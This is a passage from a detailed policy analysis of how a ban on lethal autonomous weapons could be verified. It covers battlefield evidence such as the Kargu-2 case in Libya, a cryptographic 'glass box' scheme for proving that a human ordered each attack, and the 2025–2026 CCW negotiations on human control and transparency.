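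That figure doesn't include false alarms, which could come from worn circuits, power lines or radar jamming. If each of 10,000 sensors gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate ten a day. An autonomous mode also emits nothing until somebody runs it, so the first genuine alarm might come on the first day of a war.

Continuous monitoring could make a crisis worse. Lamberth and Scharre describe a state that updates its software, merely to improve it, on the eve of a conflict. The monitors raise an alert, and other states conclude that the first state has broken the agreement.

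They also mention that putting the permitted code in read-only memory or building it into a chip would slow cheating down, because the owner would have to replace a part in every drone. At half an hour each, 50 technicians working ten hours a day would need ten days to convert 10,000 drones, and inspectors or spies might notice the work. This would make Nitze's test easier to meet, but the army would also need ten days to correct a fault in the permitted code.

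Few governments are likely to accept any of this soon, because a rival that learns enough about a drone to confirm how it fires may also learn how to stop it. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* identifies workable ways to verify some rules on data centres, but "severe political challenges" for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons.

### Limits on what inspectors can see

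States could instead limit features that are visible and hard to change. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all armed small drones, including remotely controlled ones. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile. The real concern was the nuclear warheads, but inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could check what was inside them.

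Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, since inspectors can look for bomb bays, guns and mounts under the wings. But he thinks it is too late, because around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024. Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn. Soldiers can also strap a grenade to a civilian quadcopter in minutes, so the lack of a weapon mount is little evidence that a small drone won't be used as a weapon. Limits that inspectors can check by sight are more likely to succeed for large weapons that armies do not yet depend on.

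Lamberth and Scharre also propose rules for behaviour, such as how close an armed autonomous ship may come to other vessels. Anyone nearby could check whether the ship obeys without knowing what algorithm it runs. Such rules could prevent accidents in peacetime, but seeing a ship follow them doesn't show whether a person or the software would choose its targets in a war, and an update could change how it behaves.

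Observers could also watch military exercises. European states have done this for decades, under the Vienna Document and the now defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and Altmann wants similar visits for uncrewed weapons. If observers counted 200 drones attacking separate moving targets and only 20 operators, that would suggest the drones were operating autonomously. A government that wanted to cheat would leave the autonomous mode off until the observers left. The visits might not expose this, but they would make cheating harder, because soldiers would get less practice with the autonomous mode and engineers would have to rely more on simulation and secret trials.

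### Evidence from the battlefield

Kallenborn would focus on the use of autonomous weapons in war, because their production is harder to detect than that of nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He wants investigators to establish whether an attack involved a banned weapon, so that other states can impose sanctions.

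Reaction speed is one possible sign of autonomy. If a drone turns towards a vehicle a tenth of a second after the vehicle appears from behind a building, no person made that decision. A programmer could hide this just by adding a two-second delay. The drone would react more slowly but could still attack without a radio link, which may be the main reason for making it autonomous.

Jamming could therefore provide better evidence. If a unit blocks all radio signals in a valley and drones there keep finding and attacking moving vehicles, nobody can be commanding them by radio. Investigators would still have to rule out that operators were steering the drones through optical fibres, or had locked them on to their targets before sending them into the valley.

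Large numbers are another sign of autonomy, since people can hardly control hundreds of drones individually. But operators can program hundreds of drones to fly along fixed routes, and arms control advocates have shown little concern about that. A stronger sign would be drones reacting to events, for instance if those heading for a destroyed truck immediately spread out among the remaining trucks.

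Investigators can also examine drones that have come down. They may find flight logs, images and components that they can trace to a manufacturer. Kallenborn regards a missing receiver as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, but it is weaker on its own because a drone sent to fixed coordinates that people chose doesn't need a receiver either. Investigators would also have to find a sensor and software that could select a target.

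Armies can use encryption and self-destruct mechanisms to make a weapon's memory hard to read. Even without them, a loitering munition that hits its target usually destroys its own memory. Investigators will mostly recover munitions that crashed or failed to explode, which are the least likely to contain a record of a completed attack.

Kallenborn adds that an army has to write orders and doctrine for its autonomous weapons and train soldiers to use them. Foreign intelligence services might intercept some evidence of this. For a large violation, such evidence may be the most promising kind, because thousands of drones involve many people, some of whom will talk.

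### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of autonomous weapon use shows how far an investigation can fall short of establishing whether a weapon was autonomous. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a United Nations panel's March 2021 account of the previous year's fighting. The panel reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

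The "or" in the panel's wording makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom, and "remotely engaged" could describe an attack by an operator. A weapon that doesn't require a data connection may still have one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not state for certain that such systems killed anyone.

The Turkish side denied the allegation. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, insisted that an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied it in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but acknowledged that Turkey had the technology to field this capability. Both men had an interest in denying the report, but outsiders could not check the panel's account either, because the panel kept its sources' names confidential.

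According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2. The table lists what this and other evidence could establish.

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Wreckage | That this type of drone was in Libya |
| Tests of a captured drone | Whether it could select and attack a target by itself |
| Settings in a surviving memory chip | Which mode its users had chosen |
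| Recordings of radio traffic during the attack | Whether an operator was in contact with it |
| Logs and images from the drone and its control station | Whether a person or the software selected the target |
| Orders, or testimony from the launch crew | What the crew meant the drone to do |

The public evidence consists of wreckage, the panel's account and STM's advertising, which mentioned machine learning and listed vehicles and people as targets. None of it settles what happened. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The researcher Jack McDonald pointed out that the attackers had also used howitzers and long-range rockets, which makes it hard to attribute any particular death to the drone. Matching logs from the drone and its control station would probably have been enough to show whether it was used autonomously,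 but the people under suspicion had the station.

The evidence investigators need also depends on what a treaty forbids. If it banned weapons based on their capabilities, which is how the CCW expert group characterizes them, tests of one captured Kargu-2 might prove a violation, regardless of whether a human selected the targets in Libya. If it banned only attacks that no human had ordered, investigators would need evidence about each attack. Altmann wants states to keep secure records for this purpose.

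### Does a ban need inspectors?

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

Some weapons bans don't need inspections. A 1995 protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspections, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success so far. States banned expanding bullets in war in 1899, also without inspections. Armies could easily get these bullets because police forces use them, partly to reduce the risk that a shot passes through a person and hits a bystander. In both cases, armies gave up little of military value, and a violation would leave evidence, such as blinded soldiers or flattened bullets in wounds.

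The laser and bullet bans are poor models for a ban on autonomous weapons. An army that gives up autonomous weapons loses drones that keep working under jamming and need fewer operators, and a wound doesn't show whether a person or software selected the target. Campaigners can still fairly cite the earlier bans as proof that a ban can work without inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strictest verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how states declare their facilities and inspectors visit them, take samples and compare trade records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that states have declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have confirmed most of them were destroyed. A state can also demand a surprise inspection of another, but *Verifying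 International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has ever taken place. The treaty shows that governments will accept intrusive checks, but its methods depend on factories and chemical traces, so they are of little use for drones.

Wan and colleagues see a closer parallel in biological weapons, which a state can also develop with civilian equipment and hide in legitimate work. The biological weapons treaty has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it. A state could likewise break a ban on all autonomous weapons in secret, since rivals that complied would have no reliable way to find out.

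The landmine treaty is the best model for a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It doesn't require formal inspections, but members must report on destroying their stockpiles. Reporting is enough partly because a state could not overrun its neighbour with a hidden store of mines, so honest members risk little if another cheats, and partly because mines found in the ground prove that somebody laid them.

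The comparison with mines is imperfect because drones are already a major threat to soldiers on foot in Ukraine, so an army that secretly made them autonomous might gain more than one that kept its mines. Evidence of cheating would also be much poorer. A narrow ban could still work mainly through stigma, as the ban on cluster munitions does. According to Wan and colleagues, 111 states signed that treaty, and it has damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions.

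A ban without inspectors also needs clear wording. Before the First World War, states prohibited poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and technically broke no rule. If a treaty required only that a human order each attack, an army might comply by having one operator press one button for a swarm of 300 drones.

In war, fear of retaliation usually does more to enforce such rules than their legal status. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Retaliation can deter cheating only if each side can tell what the other has done. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint both countries had shown towards cities collapsed. A ban on autonomous weapons could collapse in the same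 way after a report like the one from Libya, even if the report were wrong, unless the accused state could prove that a person had ordered the attack.

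## Can secure records prove that a human ordered an attack?

A state accused of using an autonomous weapon could clear itself with a record of the attack, if it could prove that nobody had altered the record. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to make such records. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

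Inspectors can't establish that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, but states could instead show that a person had ordered each attack. Gubrud (2014) proposed this scheme in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, in response to delegates in Geneva who had begun to ask that question. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some additions.

### Two boxes and a code

The scheme applies to remotely controlled weapons, which the proposed treaty would still allow. The operator's console records the video and other data she sees, the commands she gives, and a second video of her hands on the controls. She and her commander each hold a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon doesn't work without the keys. The main record runs from just before she selects the target until she orders the attack, and the state keeps it.

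A tamper-proof device at the console stores a hash of this record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone may know its hardware and software. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier". Inspectors from an international treaty body regularly collect these identifiers and check that the boxes still work. A thief who stole the body's whole database would have only meaningless strings of characters.

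A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the firing and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Right after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores that too.

If another state later questions the attack, the treaty body asks for the original record, computes its hash and compares the result with the stored one. Altmann expects the body to wait some months, though probably not much longer than a year, until the record no longer affects the fighting. The body could also choose attacks at random to check.

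### One attack on the road

Suppose an operator remotely controls the drone that carries twelve bombs. At 14:02:10 she selects a truck. At 14:02:31.0 she orders the attack, and the drone releases a bomb at 14:02:31.8. The console's identifier reaches the drone's box at 14:02:32.5. Eight months later, a neighbouring state claims that the drone chose the truck by itself. The table shows what the treaty body would find in this case and four others.

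| What happened | Console's box | Drone's box | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | Identifier, 14:02:31.0 | Firing at 14:02:31.8, same identifier | The order came first, and console and drone were in contact |
| The same, but the state later edited the video | Identifier, 14:02:31.0 | Firing at 14:02:31.8, same identifier | The hashes differ, so this is not the original record |
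| The drone fired by itself, and the operator pressed the button afterwards | Identifier, 14:02:31.0 | Firing at 14:02:28.4, same identifier | The order cannot have caused the firing |
| The drone fired by itself with the link cut | Nothing | Firing at 14:02:31.8, no identifier | There is no sign of a human order |
| The link failed just after the order arrived | Identifier, 14:02:31.0 | Firing at 14:02:31.8, no identifier | The times fit a human order, but nothing confirms the contact |

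A mismatch between the hashes doesn't show what changed in the video, and a damaged hard disk can cause one too. A government with something to hide might report the record lost. The treaty would therefore need a rule for missing records, for example that a state is in violation if it fails to produce more than a small share of the records requested.

Jamming is a bigger problem. It can leave an honest state with the incomplete evidence in the last row. A dishonest state can produce the same evidence by pressing the button at about the right time while its drone is out of contact and acting alone.

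Sending the identifier with the order, and preventing the drone from firing until its box has received the identifier, would largely solve this. A remotely controlled drone already needs a working link to receive the order, and the identifier adds only about 40 bytes.

This change would also make the order of events easier to prove. In the 2013 design, the identifier arrives after the attack, so the proof depends on two clocks. A cheap quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, in which case a gap of 0.8 seconds doesn't prove which event came first. The boxes could set their clocks by satellite, but both the enemy and the owner can fake the signals. If the drone's box instead receives the identifier first and includes it in the data it hashes at the moment of firing, the identifier must have existed by then, because nobody could have guessed it.

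### Weapons that destroy themselves

A loitering munition destroys its own glass box when it explodes, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes.

This is weaker evidence, because both hashes now come from equipment the state controls and no second box survives to compare with the first. The munition could add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the key never left the munition's electronics, no one could use the station to forge the munition's half of the record.

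Some drones steer themselves at the end of an attack. If the link fails during that stretch, the record ends with the operator's choice of target, so it cannot show that the drone hit the vehicle she chose. Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to work out the rules for self-destroying weapons. This is a large gap, because armies buy more single-use drones than any other kind.

### What the operator understood

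If the recording devices are sound, they prove that the record is unaltered, that the order came before the firing, and that the console and weapon were in contact. They prove much less about the operator's judgement. The record would show how long the operator looked at the image and how clear it was, which is more than outsiders know about the approvals of targets in Gaza, but not whether the operator recognised the target.

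Gubrud and Altmann want the treaty to require commanders to hold fire unless they can tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Inspectors could use the video to judge whether that was possible, if states agreed on how good the picture has to be. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) makes a similar distinction about the European Union's AI Act, saying that keeping logs can support human oversight but does not by itself fulfil the duty to provide it.

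If one operator pressed one button for a swarm of 300 drones, the same identifier would appear in 300 boxes. The scheme would expose this, but whether it broke the treaty would depend on the treaty's wording.

Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove who gave an order, since the keys show only that somebody inserted them.

### Staged scenes and missing weapons

A hash protects whatever the console recorded, even if the scene was staged. A state could have a soldier press the button whenever the software turns on a light, or it could feed the recorder artificial video. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the same limit in signed photographs and videos, where cryptography can show that a signed statement is unchanged but not that the scene was real or that everything was recorded.

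*Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that a program that signs video cannot verify that the pixels came from a real camera. Signing the picture inside the camera's sensor would make it harder to inject false video, but a real camera can still film an actor.

The time stamp makes a record harder to fake, because a false record must exist before the weapon fires and match a target that the software has only just chosen. A government would have to build a system in advance that faked a human decision for every autonomous attack. It could not invent one after a scandal, and the people who built the system might reveal it.

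The simplest way to cheat is to use weapons without boxes. By the 3/*n* rule, if the treaty body checked 150 random records and found no fault, at most about 2% of the recorded attacks would be faulty, but the check would not cover unrecorded attacks. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want states to register every remotely controlled weapon. Registration would also help investigators on the battlefield, because a wreck without the required box would be evidence of a violation whatever software it had run, although the owner could still deny that the drone was his.

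A state might also open a box and rewrite its entries before inspectors collect them. Software can chain entries so that each hash depends on the one before. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, notes that such chains protect only entries made before the log was compromised. The paper also warns against relying on an operator's own log when the operator is a party to the dispute, as the state would be here.

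The best remedy is to collect the codes often, because monthly inspections give a cheat up to a month to change the latest entries. Altmann would also let the treaty body download the codes remotely from a national server, which could cut that time to a day or less.

Daily reports could reveal how many attacks an army makes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide the number. Software hashes the day's identifiers in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. The state sends only that code. To prove later that an identifier was among 10,000 from that day, the state would have to reveal that identifier and 14 other codes. It could add dummy entries to disguise the total.

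### Secure chips and attestation

Both sides have to trust a recording device that one of them keeps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which is mainly about chips in data centres, says existing commercial security designs are likely to have important weaknesses for this role. It suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a chip to run the same calculation, and the device would lock if the results differed.

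The paper also proposes thorough tests of one randomly chosen device in every 1,000. This would catch a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 less than 10% of the time.

A small, simple device is easier to trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a data centre design that likewise limits the most sensitive parts to simple jobs, such as hashing and comparing, and has other machines evaluate the evidence. But the design relies on guards and access controls, which a drone unit near the front can hardly provide.

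Another addition is remote attestation, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes as an exchange of cryptographic messages that shows whether a distant device is running trusted software. Typically, the verifier sends a random number, and a protected part of the device's chip returns a signed hash of the software together with that number. The number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

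Attestation could show that a drone was running an approved program when it fired. This would support a claim of human control only if the program could not fire without an order. Somebody would also have to approve each update. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists known attacks, such as bypassing a device's startup checks, and warns that the keys may be difficult to manage for large numbers of drones.

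Harack and colleagues describe keeping the targeting model secret by loading it into the weapon under joint supervision and encrypting it there. Inspectors could later check the model's fingerprint, possibly even in wreckage, without seeing the model itself. Harack and colleagues are very uncertain whether this is feasible and estimate that developing it would take several years of focused work even if all went well.

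Secure chips that enforce a rule, such as one requiring a human order, are further off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls their use in military systems "still quite speculative", partly because an army might replace the restricted chip as soon as a war began.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a state could prove that its secret recogniser produced a certain output from a certain image. The methods work but are slow.

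| Source | What the proof covers | Time to produce one proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* (2026) | One run of a language model with 250,000 adjustable numbers, on a laptop | 14 seconds, against 237 for an older tool |
| *Certified but Private* (2026) | A certified property of a secret network that reads handwritten digits, with two or three layers of 20 units | 23 to 106 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | One run of a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, using an earlier method | 388 seconds |

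In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated proofs of this kind as still requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. A drone that processes many images a second could not prove each result in flight. This limit matters less for this scheme than for most uses, because the treaty body asks its questions months later, when a state can spend an hour producing proofs for one attack.

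Faster methods give weaker guarantees. The new protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes only milliseconds, but it assumes that different models leave measurably different traces in their internal calculations. Even with slower methods, it is not always clear what is guaranteed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that one well-defined scheme for proving an image classifier's outputs had no security definition for its proof of the classifier's accuracy.

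Proofs about the record may be more useful than proofs about the software, since the dispute is over whether a person gave the order. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies such proofs to signed information about photographs, so that the owner can prove facts about details without revealing them. A state might similarly prove that 21 seconds passed between the selection of the truck and the order to attack, without releasing the video. It could not prove this way that the truck carried soldiers, because nobody has a formula for checking that.

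### Military objections

The most obvious objection is that the records could expose military secrets. To address this, Altmann proposes that the state keep its data, share only hashes at first, and hand over the originals once they have lost their value in the conflict. Harack and colleagues agree that the scheme needs no speculative technology, but point out that human examiners would inevitably learn about a state's operations, personnel and equipment.

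Delaying the release of records protects secrets about some weapons better than others. A year-old video from a cheap drone reveals little if the army has replaced that model several times since. A video from a large surveillance drone shows how well its camera can see, which the enemy will want to know for as long as the drone is in service. A longer delay would protect more secrets, but other states would have less confidence in the result.

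Governments may worry even more about legal exposure. The record may include video of the people who were killed, along with the identity codes of the operator and commander. A war crimes prosecutor would want to see it, though it can also protect a soldier against a false accusation. Gubrud and Altmann want named people to answer for each use of force, so they would hardly regard this exposure as a fault, but it gives governments a strong reason to refuse the scheme. Their proposal would let a state reveal only selected details, which the treaty body could verify. States could also agree that the body may use a record only to decide whether a human gave the order. More governments might then accept the scheme, but the families of the dead would learn less.

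Altmann expects the additional cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. This is convincing for large drones. Storage would be cheap even for a million attacks, because two one-minute videos of ordinary quality take up about 75 megabytes, so all of them would fit on a few large hard disks.

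The burden is greater for mass-produced drones. A $50 box would add a tenth to the price of a $500 drone, and the army would have to register perhaps a million of them, including those that soldiers modify in workshops near the front. Putting boxes only in the control stations would cost far less because one station can launch many drones, but the treaty body would lose the weapon's independent record. A reasonable compromise would require both boxes for large, reusable weapons and only the station's box for cheap ones.

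### Starting without a treaty

States could begin depositing hashes of their records before they agree on a ban. Altmann proposes that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. If the forces accused of using the Kargu-2 autonomously in Libya had deposited hashes of their control station's records at the time, they could later have released a record and shown that they had not fabricated it after the accusation.

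A voluntary system lets a government release the records that help it and withhold the others. The system would still be informative if the government had promised to deposit a hash of the record for every attack, because it would have to deposit each hash before knowing which attacks would become controversial. Refusing to release one of those records would then look suspicious, though the real reason might still be secrecy.

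Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle, and history suggests that political will depends on circumstances. According to AMC Insights (2026), the most durable verification systems arose when rivals could lose everything if cheating went undetected and had no other way to detect it.

The engineering is also unfinished. In 2024, eleven years after the first proposal, Altmann still listed building and testing the glass boxes as work to be done, along with a systematic study of how states might cheat. Researchers could do much of this in simulations without government permission, but they would need at least one army to cooperate to test the boxes on real weapons.

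## How far have governments agreed on human control and transparency?

Governments agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, and that their use requires some form of human control and judgement. They disagree about how much control is needed, what people must be able to find out about the software, and whether new rules should be legally binding.

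### Twelve years of talks

In 2013 the parties to the CCW decided to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the meetings began in 2014. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the expert group's chair, in den Bosch, dates the creation of the formal group to 2016 and the start of its work to 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, including that accountability cannot pass to machines and that the talks should not hamper the peaceful use of autonomous technology.

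In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let states that wanted a treaty work on the same text as states that opposed one. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters in March, described the text under discussion as non-binding. Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties could block the text.

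The group met formally for 30 days, ten in each year, and from late 2024 it worked on a draft that the chair kept revising. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 parties took a common position on that draft. They included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye or the United Kingdom. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the convention.

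### Three versions of the text

The working draft of 18 December 2025 shows where the group stood before its last year of talks. On 5 June 2026 the chair circulated a new version, which became the substantive part of the draft final report of 7 July. He suggested further changes in August. The group met for its final week of talks from 31 August and adopted its report on 4 September. The table compares the provisions that matter most for human control and transparency.

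| Provision | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | Report of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Control and human judgement, with specific measures |
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | Reportedly removed |
| Ban on making or transferring weapons that have no lawful use | Yes, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Yes | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
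| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Reportedly removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | Reportedly removed |
| Legal review after a modification | Yes | Yes | Reportedly removed |

The entries marked "reportedly" rest on accounts published after the session, which the United Nations' automatic transcripts support indirectly. In the transcript of Thursday 3 September, the chair presents a revised draft that still contained the four properties, with added explanation of what they meant. If states removed them, they did so in the last day and a half. The following week, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).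 At the same meeting, the chair's summary of the adopted report mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon, but none of the four properties.

The limit on engagements was already in doubt in August. Under the December text, states would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The chair's August suggestions apparently replaced the number of engagements with the scale of operations, because one observer organisation asked him to restore the original wording. "Scale" could cover the number of strikes, but it is much less exact. An order to keep an operation small gives a commander no definite point at which to stop, unlike a limit of twelve bombs.

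The July draft also dropped a limit on targets. The December GGE on LAWS text had advised states to use autonomous weapons only within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects". The ICRC objected that the July draft no longer restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and asked states to restore the restriction. Neither version banned autonomous weapons that target people.

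None of these deletions cancels an existing legal duty. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, and every attacker must still observe distinction, proportionality and precautions. But the text was also meant as a starting point for future negotiations, so a delegation that wants to restore a deleted provision will have to persuade the others again.

### Four disputed words

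Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft covered the four properties that the imaginary munition in the snowy valley illustrated, but they were missing in December. Participants noticed the omission at a January consultation, which Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, and the chair later restored the properties. The arguments about them in the final week were some of the clearest of the whole process, and are recorded in the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

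Pakistan made the most systematic case for keeping predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the draft. Another paragraph of the draft asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with the law. To do this, they must be able to foresee how the weapon will behave (predictability), and their forecast is useful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan argued are impossible afterwards without traceability and explainability. It called the four properties the "load-bearing connection" between human judgement and accountability.

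Investigators of the strike on the logging truck, for example, would have very little to examine if the munition had kept no record of its score and threshold.

Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, and added that people need to understand how a system reaches an outcome to find its biases. Brazil derived the need for predictability and reliability from the legal duty to anticipate and limit an attack's effects, and the need for traceability and explainability from accountability. The ICRC called all four "bridging concepts" between the law and the technology.

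Most of the objections were narrower than a demand to delete the whole provision.

| State | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | With "adequately" | Keep | With "adequately" | With "adequately" |
| Türkiye | With a qualifier | With a qualifier | No objection raised | No objection raised |
| India | Willing to work on it | Willing to work on it | Reservations | Reservations |
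| Israel | With "sufficiently" | Keep | Serious concerns | Serious concerns |
| Russia | Unclear | Not singled out | Unclear | Unclear |
| China | Delete | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Not in its proposed wording | Tests to assess it | Not in its proposed wording | Not in its proposed wording |

Russia complained that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how states would apply them, but offered to work on definitions. India pointed out that "explainable" and "traceable" are not terms of humanitarian law, have no common interpretation, and leave designers unsure what to build. Israel also saw no clear link between the terms and humanitarian law. China wanted to avoid too much interference in countries' domestic affairs.

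The complaint about unclear terms is much stronger for explainability than for traceability. Engineers have several methods for explaining a recogniser's output, and some produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the network, so a state could reasonably ask which methods would count. Traceability mostly requires the weapon to record its inputs, computations and actions. Later in the same speech, India proposed that states should ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" for the weapons throughout their lives. India wanted to track the weapons to keep them from terrorists, which is a different task from reconstructing an attack, but a government willing to take on the first task should be able to understand the second.

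The July draft called for weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. In August the chair removed "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye objected that "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", or for any other complex system, although nobody in the debate had asked for absolute predictability. Norway replied that a good-faith reading would not require certainty, but that it could consider restoring a qualifier if that helped. France also supported a qualifier, because with machine learning "total explainability may not always be possible or necessary".

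Türkiye was right about learning systems, because testers can't try every image a recognition system might encounter. But "adequately" leaves open who decides what is adequate. A manufacturer could call a drone adequately predictable after 300 summer trials, while people in a roadside village where it is used in winter might disagree.

The United States made a more fundamental objection, arguing that humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon system, only duties about how to conduct attacks. It proposed that states test weapons so that people can understand their capabilities, limitations and effects, and can use them in line with the rules on attack. This would cover much of what a commander needs to know before launch, but it would be less useful to an investigator afterwards because it does not require record-keeping.

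The Pentagon's directive requires the technology and data in its autonomous weapons to be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant personnel. The United States was therefore resisting an international recommendation that resembles its domestic policy. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the United States can change its own directive whenever it likes and may not want other countries to treat its good practice as a legal standard. But the directive does weaken any suggestion that armed forces cannot work with these terms.

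No delegation in that debate asked to delete only reliability. Reliability is also the least useful of the four properties for predicting how a weapon will behave in a new place.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The December text and the July draft both prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC considered this one of the essential provisions. In its view, the prohibition and the four properties together put into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

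The United States called the provision unclear and duplicative, because another paragraph already required all use to comply with the law. It could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but not a new prohibition. Israel wanted to keep "limited" and delete "anticipated". It argued that Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited, but requires attackers only to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available. It also argued that a rule requiring a weapon's effects to be foreseeable would be impossible to follow, because unexpected things happen in war.

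These two objections are difficult to reconcile, because a provision that only repeats existing law would not create the impossible new standard that Israel feared. Austria found the concerns hard to understand, since the provision had long been in the text and, in its view, fully reflected existing obligations.

Suppose the commander on the twenty-kilometre road has a drone that engineers have never tested in heavy dust, and a dust storm is coming. Under the draft, he could not use the drone in the storm, because nobody can anticipate what it will strike. Under Israel's wording, he could say that he assessed the risk as well as he could with the information he had, even though he had no data on how the drone performs in dust. Israel could fairly reply that he must still take precautions, and that a commander who launches without any relevant data has not taken them. But then a duty to anticipate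 already exists in some form, and writing it down would mainly stop people from using ignorance as an excuse.

Israel's point is stronger when the commander has good data and something unforeseeable still happens. A phrase such as "reasonably anticipated" would have made the draft safer by protecting the commander in that case.

### A ban on making unlawful weapons

The argument over production followed a similar pattern. The December text barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that have no lawful use, but let them keep small quantities for training and developing countermeasures.

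By the last week, this second part had been removed, and several governments objected. South Korea noted that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, from which the provision borrowed its language, contains such an exception. Canada and Sweden had similar concerns, and India suggested returning to the earlier, balanced version. Türkiye and Israel wanted the whole paragraph deleted. Türkiye feared consequences for defence planning and industry, while Israel thought the CCW should deal with the use of weapons.

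Russia wanted the ban on producing unlawful weapons deleted. It argued that the ban would be nonsensical because states must already review new weapons, so an unlawful one should never reach production. Norway answered that the two provisions work together, since the review finds that a weapon is unlawful and the ban then prohibits the state from manufacturing it. Russia's argument also assumes that states carry out honest reviews, although few are known to have a regular procedure.

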